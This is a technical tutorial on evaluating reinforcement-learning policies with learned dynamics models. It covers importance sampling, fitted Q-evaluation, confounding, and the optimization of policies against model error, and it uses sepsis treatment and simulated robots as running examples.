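# Evaluating policies in learned dynamics models, and how optimized policies exploit model error

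## Evaluating a policy without running it

A learned dynamics model is fitted to recorded data and predicts what happens next when someone takes a given action in a given situation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, researchers use such models to estimate how well a policy, or decision rule, would perform before anyone uses it. Errors in the model carry over into the estimate. They matter more when researchers search for the policy with the highest estimate, because the search tends to find policies whose performance the model overestimates.

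Sepsis treatment shows why it is useful to estimate how well a policy would perform without running it. Doctors in intensive care who treat sepsis, an infection accompanied by organ dysfunction, must decide every few hours how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that supports blood pressure. Letting an untested computer rule make those choices would put patients at risk, but hospitals have records of what doctors chose and who survived. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses the records of 19,275 sepsis patients to show how evaluating a policy from past records alone can go wrong. The stakes are lower when a company wants to change what its website recommends, but the procedure is much the same. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes how companies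 assess candidate recommendation policies on historical data before any live test.

### States, actions and value

Gottesman and colleagues cut each patient's stay into four-hour steps. The state is a summary of the patient at one step, built from 47 measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. The action is the treatment during that step, one of 25 combinations of five fluid dose levels and five vasopressor dose levels. The reward is a number that scores the immediate result. It is zero until the last step, when it is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. A policy picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The behavior policy is the one the doctors followed when they chose the actions in the log, and the target policy is the one being evaluated.

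A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor and the dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action). "Markov" means that the current state is assumed to hold everything from the past that bears on what comes next. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) notes that most work in the field makes this assumption even where the records show only part of the true situation. The assumption can fail badly in medicine. Sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and also die more often, so a state that leaves out severity makes treatment look harmful. The way the state summarizes a patient also affects which policy is learned. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process from different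 random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices.

The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. The return is the discounted sum of rewards in one run, and the value of a policy π is its expected return:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

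Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $H$ is the last step, and the expectation averages over starting states, the policy's choices and chance events in the world. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter, and is 20 for γ = 0.95. In the sepsis records, 21% of patients died and the average stay lasted 13 steps, so at that discount factor the doctors' policy has a value of about 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or 30. A policy under which every patient survived a stay of the same length would have a value of about 50.

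If we could run the target policy on many patients, we would average the returns. Off-policy evaluation means estimating that average from data that a different policy collected. The three main families of methods are importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and model-based evaluation.

### Reweighting the logged runs

Importance sampling keeps the recorded outcomes and changes how much each one counts. A run that the target policy would have produced more often than the doctors did gets a larger weight, and an unlikely run gets a smaller one. For a run with actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$ the weight is

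$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behavior policy. The estimate is the average of weight times return. Nobody has to know how patients respond to treatment, because those probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio. If the behavior probabilities are known and every action the target policy might take had some chance of appearing in the log, the estimate is correct on average. Doctors do not write down probabilities, though, so in practice analysts have to estimate $\pi_b$ as well, and that brings in some bias.

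*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a small example. A log holds twelve runs of four steps each, and at each step the operator of an engine tossed a fair coin to decide whether to keep or replace it. The target policy always keeps a low-mileage engine and replaces a high-mileage one, so each logged action that matches it multiplies the run's weight by 2, and each mismatch multiplies the weight by 0. Only one of the twelve runs matches at all four steps. It has a weight of 16 and a return of 2.224, so the estimate is 16 × 2.224 / 12, or 2.97, against a true value of 2.05. Weighted importance sampling, a common fix, divides by the total weight instead of the number of runs. Here it gives 2.224, the return of the one matching run.

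Longer runs make this much worse, because the weight is a product of per-step ratios. Suppose the target policy was 1.2 times as likely as the doctors to choose each action. After 50 steps the weight is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. If the ratio was 0.8 at every step, the weight is about 0.00001. The average then depends on whether the log happens to include a few rare runs with very large weights. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the curse of horizon. For a simulated family-support program, where the only decision is whether to make an extra home visit, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the exact variance of the weights as 2.8 for runs of 4 steps, 256 for 16 steps and 5.8 billion for 64. Estimating this variance from 100,000 simulated runs gave a lower figure for 64 steps than for 32, because the runs that produce nearly all of the variance were too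 rare to appear in the sample.

In the sepsis records, Gottesman and colleagues found that on average only 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test set had a nonzero weight under the learned policy. Their stays were also unusually short, at 3.7 steps against an average of 13. Even a policy that always copies the doctors' most common action in each state gave only 167 patients a nonzero weight. One of their estimators ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. Only patients who received neither fluid nor vasopressors count toward that policy, and they were less ill to begin with.

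The length of the time step also matters. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, divided the same patient stays into steps of one, two, four and eight hours and computed the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would be as informative. The highest value among their candidate policies was above 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps, because shorter steps gave the policies more chances to differ from the clinicians' decisions.

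Per-decision importance sampling slows the growth by applying to each reward only the ratios up to that step. This helps when rewards arrive along the way, but not for sepsis, where the only reward comes at the end. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* proposes reweighting by how often each policy visits a given state and action, which removes the product of ratios over time but requires an estimate of those visit frequencies. When the state space is large, no method can avoid the exponential growth in general without further assumptions, according to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025).

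Reweighting can't evaluate an action that the behavior policy never took, because the ratio has a zero in its denominator and the log contains no outcome to reweight. This is a problem of coverage, or overlap, which is the extent to which the logged data contain the states and actions that the target policy would visit. Learned policies often visit states and actions that the log covers poorly. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) studied a learned rule for starting the drug vasopressin, using records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to a summary by the reviewer Jason Lesnick, the rule called for the drug in 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. So at least 56% of the patients went without a drug that the rule would have given them, and any estimate of how they would have fared on it has to come from other patients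 who did receive it.

### Learning values or learning dynamics

Fitted Q-evaluation drops the weights and learns a function instead. The function, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy from then on. The analyst takes each logged step, with its state, action, reward $r$ and next state $s'$, finds the action $a'$ that the target policy would choose in $s'$, and fits $Q$ so that

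$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

The fit repeats until the values settle, and the estimate is the average of $Q$ over starting states. Bootstrapping, which updates one state's value from the estimated value of the next, lets the method join pieces of different runs, so no single patient needs to have received the target policy's treatment from beginning to end. *RoboFQE* (2026) applies the method to robots that act on camera images, without a dynamics model or an estimate of the behavior policy. If the log has no example of $a'$ in a state like $s'$, however, $Q(s',a')$ is an extrapolation, and bootstrapping passes it back to earlier states. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly warns of high bias when coverage is poor.

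The model-based method learns the dynamics and then simulates. Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, set out the procedure:

1. Fit a model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action.
2. Draw a starting state from the data.
3. Let the policy choose an action and the model supply the next state and reward, and repeat to the end of the horizon.
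4. Add up the discounted rewards, then average over many such simulated runs, called rollouts.

Because the dynamics do not depend on which policy chooses the actions, one model can be used to evaluate any number of target policies, whereas fitted Q-evaluation needs a new fit for each. However, the model takes its own earlier predictions as input, so small errors can build on one another (compounding error).

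Learning a model and then training a policy in it goes back to two 1990 proposals, Richard Sutton's Dyna and Jürgen Schmidhuber's pairing of a controller with a learned model of its world. Both aimed to improve policies. Zhang and colleagues trace model-based evaluation to work such as Cosmin Paduraru's in 2007, and say that earlier studies mostly covered small problems with finite sets of states and actions, where a table can replace a neural network.

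In such a table, the model-based method and fitted Q-evaluation give the same answer if both simply match the observed frequencies. In larger problems, they differ in how they fill in the parts of the table that the data leave blank. In the table-based model of *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), a state and action that never occur together in the log get a reward of zero and an equal chance of leading to every state. A related table in the same work, equivalent to fitted Q-evaluation, gives such a pair zero reward and no future, so its value is zero, which on the sepsis scale means even odds of death. A neural network also fills the blanks, by extending patterns it found elsewhere, but its assumption is harder to identify.

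Where the logged data lack coverage, a model relies on the assumption that its predictions generalize. Weak data therefore bias its estimates, whereas in importance sampling they increase the variance. In the simulated family-support program, with 500 logged runs of 16 steps, per-decision importance sampling had a root-mean-square error of 1.14 and hardly any bias. A deliberately misspecified model had a smaller error of 0.41, but its estimates were 0.38 too high on average, with a spread of about 0.17 around their mean. More runs of the same kind would reduce the importance-sampling error but leave most of the model's error in place.

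High variance is easier to notice in reported results than bias. In the sepsis study, the unweighted importance sampling estimates fell outside the possible range of −100 to +100 by many orders of magnitude. The model-based estimates were all close to 70, and a reader would have to compare them with the benchmark of 50 for zero mortality to see that the model was predicting no deaths and shorter stays. Doubly robust estimators try to get some of the benefits of both approaches by correcting a fitted value function with importance weights. Some clinical researchers report several kinds of estimate side by side, as in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026). Agreement among these estimates provides limited reassurance, because they all use the same log and share its gaps.

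### Scoring, selecting and optimizing

How much a model's errors matter depends on how people use its estimates. Errors matter least when the model is used to score one fixed policy that was chosen without it. The score may be too high or too low, and only errors in the states that the policy visits affect it.

Choosing the best of several policies requires less accuracy from the model than estimating their values, in that an error common to all the candidates cancels out of the comparison. *DT^2* (2026) relies on this when it ranks policies with fitted Q-evaluation, which may misestimate their absolute values. But errors cancel only to the extent that the candidates share them. Two policies that lead into different gaps in the data can have quite different errors, and the policy with the highest estimate is then more likely than the others to be overestimated.

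Optimizing a policy, which means training it inside the model, selects most strongly for model errors that raise predicted reward. Training compares many policies and keeps moving toward higher predicted reward, whether that reward is real or a mistake in the model. The second case is called model exploitation. Learned value functions create the same problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull toward treatments that doctors rarely gave in comparable states and that therefore cannot be verified from the records. Gottesman and colleagues had seen it in their own policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the log had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment looked better because it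 had almost no record. They also built their model from the same training records that had produced the policy. The score of 70 therefore probably reflects both ordinary model error and a policy that had already moved toward that error.

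## Fitting a dynamics model to logged data

To fit a dynamics model, an analyst first splits the log into transition records, each containing a state, the action taken in it, the reward that followed and the next state, written (s, a, r′, s′). In the smallest of the simulated robot tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, each state has five numbers, each action has one, and there are 40,000 records. Their humanoid running task has 67 numbers per state, 21 per action and three million records.

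The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which looks for the model that gives the recorded outcomes the highest probability. Writing θ for the weights of a neural network, training minimizes

$$\ell(\theta)=-\sum_{(s,a,r',s')}\log p_\theta(s',r'\mid s,a)$$

The standard network takes in the state and action and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward and for every number in the next state, which together define a Gaussian distribution. For a single number $x$ with predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, the loss is, up to a constant,

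$$\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma$$

If the network's prediction of a patient's blood pressure is off by 10 points, the error adds 2 to the loss when the predicted standard deviation σ is 5, and 0.5 when σ is 10. But doubling σ also adds 0.69 to the loss on every record, regardless of the error. Training therefore pushes σ toward the typical size of the network's errors.

A large network can memorize its training records, so analysts hold some out for testing. Zhang and colleagues trained on 80% of the records, used the other 20% to compare 48 combinations of network size, learning rate and other settings, and kept the combination with the lowest held-out loss. Neighboring steps within a run are similar, so holding out whole runs is a stricter test than holding out single records.

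The model also has to predict when a run ends. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, fitted a table-based model to data from a small sepsis simulator and treated death and discharge as absorbing states, which a rollout never leaves. Their runs stop after 20 steps, and patients still in treatment then get a reward of zero. Labeling such a run as a death or a discharge would add a false transition to the data. Mistakes about endings can cause large errors in a policy's estimated value. On the sepsis scale used earlier, with γ = 0.95, survival is worth 51 points after 13 steps and 70 after seven, so a model that predicts discharge six steps too early adds 19 points per survivor even though no more patients survive.

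Oberst and Sontag also had to fill in outcomes for the state-action pairs that never occurred in their data. They assumed that all of these pairs lead to death, and confirmed that the policy they trained in the model never chose one.

### Training several models

An ensemble is a set of networks fitted to the same log. Each starts from different random weights and usually trains on its own resample of the records, drawn with replacement. The networks tend to make similar predictions where records are plentiful, but they extrapolate differently where records are scarce. Their disagreement therefore measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. The variance that each network outputs should reflect randomness in the world itself.

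*Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) compares three ways to turn the predictions of several networks into one uncertainty score, which some training methods subtract from the reward. Suppose two networks predict blood pressures of 90 and 110, each with a standard deviation of 5. The first score is the largest gap between two means, which is 20. The second is the standard deviation of the pooled prediction, which is √(5² + 10²), or 11.2, and combines disagreement with randomness. The third is the largest standard deviation that any single network outputs, which is 5 and does not reflect disagreement.

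Pooling an ensemble's predictions can overstate the error. On logged data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Benechehab and colleagues found that the true next states fell too often near the middle of the ensemble's predicted range. On one of the datasets, their miscalibration measure (zero for a perfectly calibrated model) was 0.23 for the ensemble and 0.12 for a single network of the same type.

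Disagreement between networks is more dangerous when it understates the model's error than when it overstates it. Networks with the same design and training data can all make the same mistake, and their disagreement is then small despite the error.

### Predicting one number at a time

The standard Gaussian model treats the dimensions of the next state as independent given the current state and action, which can produce impossible states. For example, simulators often store an angle as its sine and cosine, whose squares must add up to 1. A model that samples the two separately can return a pair that matches no angle.

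An autoregressive model predicts the first number, then the second given the first, and so on:

$$p(s',r'\mid s,a)=p(r'\mid s,a,s')\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s'_i\mid s,a,s'_1,\dots,s'_{i-1})$$

Conditioning each number in the next state on the earlier ones requires no independence assumption. Training takes about as long as before, because the earlier numbers come from the recorded next state and all the predictions can run in parallel. Rollouts are slower, since the model has to predict the numbers one at a time. One simulated step of the humanoid takes 68 passes through the network instead of one.

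In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the autoregressive design had a lower held-out loss on every task, and even small autoregressive networks beat large standard ones. The benefit for evaluation varied by task. On the humanoid task, the rank correlation between estimated and true policy values rose from 0.35 to 0.90. On the fish-swimming task, it was already 0.95 and barely changed. On a ball-insertion task, the autoregressive model's correlation was negative.

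A model with better one-step predictions can still produce worse long rollouts. On Hopper data from a random policy, Benechehab and colleagues' autoregressive model explained 99.9% of the variance one step ahead but only 50% after ten steps. At ten steps, a single standard network explained 80% and the ensemble 94%. They suggest that rare large errors hardly affect the one-step loss but compound once the model runs on its own output. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, suspect that errors also accumulate within a step, from one predicted number to the next.

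### Why a low held-out error is not enough

Held-out records come from the same behavior policy as the training records. A low held-out loss therefore means that the model predicts well, on average, in the situations that this policy produced, and the target policy may produce others. Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, derive what the error in a value estimate depends on instead. If the rewards are known, and $\hat P$ and $P$ are the learned and true dynamics, then

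$$\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)=\gamma\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\,\hat V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\,\hat V(s')\Big]$$

The outer expectation is over the states and actions that the target policy reaches in the real world. The difference in brackets measures the one-step prediction error by how much it changes the model's value of the next state, $\hat V(s')$. Mispredicting a laboratory result that doesn't affect survival adds nothing to this sum but increases the likelihood loss.

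Suppose a model is wrong only about severely ill patients who go untreated, and overrates their next state by one point. If these cases make up 1% of the steps under the doctors' policy, the model overrates that policy by 0.95 × 20 × 0.01, or about 0.2 points, where 0.95 is the discount factor and 20 is the effective horizon. The same model, with the same held-out loss, overrates a target policy by 7.6 points if these cases make up 40% of that policy's steps.

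Held-out loss still carries some information. Zhang and colleagues fitted 96 models on each of four tasks and compared their loss with the accuracy of their value estimates. The models with the lowest losses generally evaluated policies well, but among the rest, loss was only weakly related to accuracy, and it was a poor guide for ranking the standard networks. Their logs also made the test fairly easy, because they came from agents recorded while learning and so covered many levels of skill. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022) tried a harder case. They trained models on data from one fixed, mediocre robot policy and tested them on data from other policies. The standard model fitted its own data slightly better than the alternatives did, but its error on the other policies' data grew as training went on.

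### Weighting errors by their effect on value

Voloshin and colleagues turn their formula into a training objective. For a candidate model $\hat P$, it is

$$L(w,V,\hat P)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[w(s,a)\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde s\sim\hat P}V(\tilde s)-V(s')\big)\Big]$$

Here $w$ is the ratio of how often the target policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the log, and $V$ is a value function. The analyst knows neither exactly, so minimax model learning uses a class of candidates for each and picks the model with the smallest worst-case loss over both classes. If the classes contain the right functions, this worst-case loss bounds the error of the value estimate.

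On a version of Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the method reduced evaluation error by nearly a factor of ten compared with maximum likelihood. But each update has to solve an inner maximization, which is practical mainly for function classes where the maximum has a closed-form solution. Like importance sampling, the method also requires the log to cover every state and action that the target policy visits. For a small tabular model with data on every state-action pair, the method and maximum likelihood both give the observed frequencies, so the method helps only when the model is too simple to be right everywhere.

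A model chosen for evaluating policies can be a bad model for training them. In one of Voloshin and colleagues' tests, the real system was noisy but all the candidate models were deterministic. Their method selected a model that reproduced the effect of the noise on value better than the model with the correct average dynamics did. The best policy in the selected model would have done worse in the real system than the best policy in the model with the correct average dynamics.

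Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification*, argue that guarding against the worst case is too cautious when every available model is wrong somewhere. A model only has to be accurate on the states and actions that the policy under consideration visits. They therefore score each pair of policy and model by the policy's value in that model, minus a penalty for the model's error on those states and actions and a penalty for visits that the logged data hardly covers. In a one-dimensional control problem where each model was right about only part of the state space, their method found the best policy and minimax model learning did not.

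The evidence from larger tasks is weaker. On one Hopper dataset, the policies selected by Dong and colleagues' method earned 809 on average, against 379 for the best minimax variant, but the standard deviations over five runs were around 500. On a dataset from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a minimax variant did better. The method also has to estimate how densely the log and each simulated policy cover the state space, which took 10,000 rollouts for every pair of policy and model. It searches a finite list of policies and models, and because its score is not differentiable, it can select a policy but not train one directly.

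### When the log omits a cause

All of these methods assume that the records include every variable that influenced both the action and the outcome. If one is missing, the log is confounded. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but half are severely ill and the doctors can tell which. The doctors give a strong drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, and the drug helps both groups.

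| Patients | Share given the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (500) | 20% | 95% | 90% |
| Severe (500) | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| All, as the log shows them | 50% | 67% | 82% |

The model's training data contain only the last row, so it predicts that the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points. In fact, giving the drug to everyone would raise survival from 70% to 77.5%. Survival under the doctors' policy is 74.5%. The model predicts that never using the drug would raise survival by 7.5 points relative to the doctors' policy, but it would actually lower survival by 4.5 points.

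Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, write out what a fitted model converges to when a cause $z$ is missing from the records:

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_z p(s'\mid s,z,a)\,p(z\mid s,a)$$

The error comes from the last factor, the share of severe cases among patients who received the treatment. That share is 80% for the drug, but it would be 50% under a policy that treats everyone. More data would only bring the estimate closer to 67%. The usual checks would not reveal the error. Held-out patients had the same doctors, so 67% predicts their survival very well, and the members of an ensemble would all give that estimate. Importance sampling also gives 67%, because it reweights the same treated patients using the same incomplete records.

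Oberst and Sontag used a patient simulator, so they could measure a policy's true performance. Each simulated patient has four vital signs and is discharged only when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. The behavior policy was close to optimal and had access to the full patient state, including glucose and whether the patient had diabetes. Oberst and Sontag deleted those two variables from 1,000 recorded runs, fitted a model to the remaining data and trained a new policy in that model. The new policy scored higher than the behavior policy under both the model and weighted importance sampling, but it did worse when they ran it in the simulator.

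They traced the mistake by using the model to reconstruct what would have happened to each recorded patient under the new policy. In about 10% of the runs, the model predicted that a patient who had died would probably have lived. In one such case, the policy stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. Glucose problems were rare, so the model had learned that patients whose other three signs are normal usually go home once treatment stops. A doctor with the full chart could spot the error. The value estimate from the reconstructed runs was still as optimistic as before, so the method helps reviewers find suspicious cases but does not correct the estimate.

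Real records have similar gaps. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, warn that when patients move to comfort care, doctors withdraw treatment for reasons the data may omit, and a learned policy may copy the withdrawal. A sensor mismatch can have the same effect in robotics. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) tests a Hopper whose logged controller received the thigh joint angle while the new learner did not. Adding good logged data did not help the learner.

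### Correcting for how actions were selected

A model fitted to complete logs can still get the effect of an action wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a controller that tries to keep a ball at height 62.5. At each step it pushes the ball by about (62.5 − y)/15, where y is the current height, and the next height is y plus the push, plus noise. Because the controller follows this rule closely, y is nearly equal to 62.5 minus 15 times the push. A model can therefore predict the next height almost equally well as 62.5 minus 14 times the push, which would mean that pushing the ball up makes it go down. Standard training did produce a model with the wrong sign. The few records where the controller departed slightly from its rule contain the information needed to correct it.

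Chen and colleagues' method, GALILEO, gives such records more weight. Its ideal objective is to minimize the model's error on whichever policy's data would make that error largest. Nobody can collect that data offline, so the method approximates it in a loop:

1. Imitate the behavior policy from the log.
2. Run the imitation inside the current model to generate artificial records.
3. Train two classifiers to tell artificial records from real ones, one using state, action and next state, the other only state and action. The difference between their verdicts isolates errors in the predicted next state.
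4. Update the model so that its records become harder to tell apart from real ones, with extra weight on real records that it reproduces badly, and repeat from step 2.

Chen and colleagues applied GALILEO at a food-delivery company that pays couriers allowances when supply is short. Managers had raised allowances when few couriers were available, so a standard model predicted that higher allowances reduce supply, and a policy trained in that model would have abolished the allowances. GALILEO correctly predicted that higher allowances increase supply, and data from randomized trials supported its predictions. Policies planned with its model then raised supply by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points in live tests in six cities. On simulated robots, GALILEO ranked unseen policies better than the competing methods, but over full runs of 1,000 steps neither it nor any other model in the comparison produced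 a reasonable policy.

GALILEO's derivation assumes that the state is complete and that every action had some chance of being chosen in every state. The method could not correct the model's error in the drug example. A model that predicts 67% survival with the drug and 82% without it generates records that match the log exactly, so the classifiers cannot distinguish generated records from logged ones. Reweighting can give treated and untreated patients equal influence, but four in five of the treated patients are still severe cases, and no recorded variable identifies them.

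### Knowledge from outside the log

Predicting beyond what the log supports requires an assumption about how the world works, and physics is the most familiar source of such assumptions. If the next state really is a linear function of the current state and action, coefficients estimated in one region hold in all others, including those the log doesn't cover. An engineer who has approximate equations of motion can keep them as a baseline and fit only the difference between the equations and the data. Voloshin and colleagues give a version of their loss for this case. Far from the data, the prediction is only as good as the equations and the learned correction.

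Another possible assumption is that some mechanisms are the same in different environments. Yin and colleagues loosely assume this when they pretrain one model on 1.3 million runs from 80 simulated environments, then adapt it to a new robot's log. Pretraining reduced the average prediction error for 12 of 15 logs. It made an ensemble of standard networks worse, so transfer depends on the model's design as well as on what the environments share. Yin and colleagues' model also can't predict values outside its training range, because it sorts each number into bins between the recorded minimum and maximum.

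Liao and colleagues make the assumption explicit by drawing a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and marking every mechanism that might differ between hospitals. If the marked differences do not affect the outcome when certain recorded variables are held fixed, an effect measured in one hospital carries over to the other. Data from several hospitals can also be combined, with each hospital's data used to estimate a different part of the effect.

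A causal graph can also show how to deal with a hidden cause. If severity had been recorded in the drug example, the analyst could compute survival separately for mild and severe patients and average the two equally, which gives the correct 77.5%. When severity is not recorded, it may help to use a proxy, a recorded variable that is correlated with the hidden one. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use proxies to correct the expected reward, assuming the proxies reflect the hidden cause closely enough for the calculation to be inverted. Their transition model is still an average over the behavior policy's choices.

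An instrument is a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the action. For example, the hospital might sometimes run out of the drug for reasons unrelated to its patients. On those days nobody gets it and survival is 70%, compared with 74.5% on normal days, when half the patients get it. The drug therefore adds about 9 percentage points for the patients whom doctors choose to treat, even though the fitted model predicts that survival would rise to 82% if nobody got it. This estimate is valid only if the shortages are otherwise unrelated to survival. If the drug tends to run out when the ward is overcrowded, some of the extra deaths are due to crowding, and the analyst cannot detect this if the log does not record crowding.

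## Running the evaluation and measuring its accuracy

To estimate a policy's value in a fitted model, the analyst runs many rollouts and averages their discounted returns. Each rollout stops at a terminal state, such as death or discharge, or at the horizon. The analyst has to decide where the rollouts start, how long they may run, how many to run and how to use an ensemble if there is one.

The start states should resemble those the policy will face in use, because a policy's value is an average over starting states. Yin and colleagues start one rollout from the first state of each logged run, which gives about 1,000 rollouts per policy. That works if future patients will resemble past ones. If the policy is meant for a hospital with sicker patients, that hospital's admission records are a better source. Starting rollouts from the middle of a run instead measures how well the policy would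 do if it took over a treatment that someone else had started.

A hospital stay has a natural end, so the horizon is needed only to stop rollouts that never finish. In tasks without a natural end, the discount factor determines how long a rollout must be. Yin and colleagues use γ = 0.995, which gives an effective horizon of 200 steps. If rewards are steady, stopping after 200 steps would leave out 37% of the value, and stopping after 1,000 would leave out 0.7%. Their rollouts run for 2,000 steps, which leaves out almost none of the value, but gives the model more steps in which to make errors.

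One common way to use an ensemble is to pick one member at random for each prediction, so that no single network's mistakes dominate a whole rollout. Zhang and colleagues combined their four best models and saw some improvement over the single best one. The other common way is to evaluate the policy separately in each member. If five members put its value at 58, 62, 65, 66 and 74, the average is 65 and the spread indicates that the estimate is uncertain. Picking members at random hides that spread in the ordinary variation between rollouts.

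### Sampling error and model bias

The average return of n rollouts differs by chance from the policy's exact value in the model. This sampling error is about σ/√n, the standard error, where σ is the standard deviation of the returns. If σ is 20, the standard error is 2 with 100 rollouts and 0.2 with 10,000.

More rollouts do not reduce model bias, the difference between the policy's value in the model and its value in the world. Suppose a policy is worth 50 in the world and 65 in the model. With 100 rollouts, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 61 to 69. With 10,000, it runs from 64.6 to 65.4. Neither interval contains the true value, and the narrower one looks more trustworthy. The root-mean-square error falls only from 15.1 to 15.0.

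The evaluation can therefore stop once the standard error is small compared with the differences that matter. Using the same start states and random numbers for two policies cancels some of the noise in their comparison. With 100 independent rollouts per policy, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 2.8. If sharing the random numbers gives the paired returns a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 1.3.

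The standard error also doesn't account for the log being a sample. Records from another thousand patients would have produced a somewhat different model. An analyst can estimate how much this matters by repeatedly resampling the logged runs with replacement, refitting the model, and rerunning the evaluation. The spread of the results reflects chance in the log, but not the error from a missing variable or a gap in coverage, because every resample has the same problem.

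### Scoring estimates against true values

Measuring model bias requires the true values. Researchers can get them in a simulator, where they can run each target policy as often as they like. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, score estimates in three ways:

- **Absolute error** is the distance between a policy's estimated and true value, $|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)|$, averaged over policies.
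- **Rank correlation** compares the order of the policies by estimated value with their order by true value. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For N policies without ties, it equals $1-6\sum d^2/(N(N^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a policy's two ranks.
- **Regret@1** is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy with the highest estimate. Regret@k uses the best of the k policies with the highest estimates, which suits an analyst who can afford to try k policies in the world.

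The three measures can each favor a different estimator. In this invented case, X, Y and Z are estimators and A to E are the policies they evaluate:

| Policy | True value | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 52 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 75 | 25 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 70 | 55 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 8.4 | 29 | 13 |
| **Rank correlation** | | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
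| **Regret@1** | | 40 | 10 | 0 |

X's estimates are exact for four policies and have the smallest average error, but its one wrong estimate makes the worst policy look best. Y greatly overestimates every policy but ranks them in nearly the right order. Z ranks the four weaker policies in reverse order but correctly ranks the best one first.

Regret is the most relevant measure for someone who only has to pick a policy. It is noisy, though, because it depends on a single choice, and an estimator can get a regret of zero by luck. Prudencio and colleagues note that people may also need to know the chosen policy's value in absolute terms before deploying it, to judge the cost and danger.

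### The DOPE benchmark

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, complained that researchers tested their estimators under such different conditions that nobody could tell which one to use. Their comparison covered only tasks with discrete actions and logs that contained every action the target policy might take. Fu and colleagues' benchmark, DOPE (deep off-policy evaluation), adds robot control tasks with continuous actions and logs with poor coverage. Each task comes with 10 to 96 target policies, and Fu and colleagues ran each policy at least 1,000 times to find its true value.

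The benchmark has two halves, named after the datasets they use. The RL Unplugged half has nine simulated tasks, from swinging up a pole to making a humanoid run. It uses the same varied logs as Zhang and colleagues. Its target policies were trained on those logs, and their behavior tends to stay close to what the logs contain. The D4RL half is harder. Its logs come from sources such as random policies, human demonstrators and skilled controllers that show little variety, while most of its target policies learned by interacting with the simulator instead of from the logs. Hopper, for example, has five logs and 11 target policies that range from random to expert.

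Fu and colleagues tested importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation, a doubly robust estimator and two methods that estimate how often each policy visits a state. On RL Unplugged, they also tested Zhang and colleagues' two dynamics models. The table shows medians over the nine tasks, with regret expressed as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

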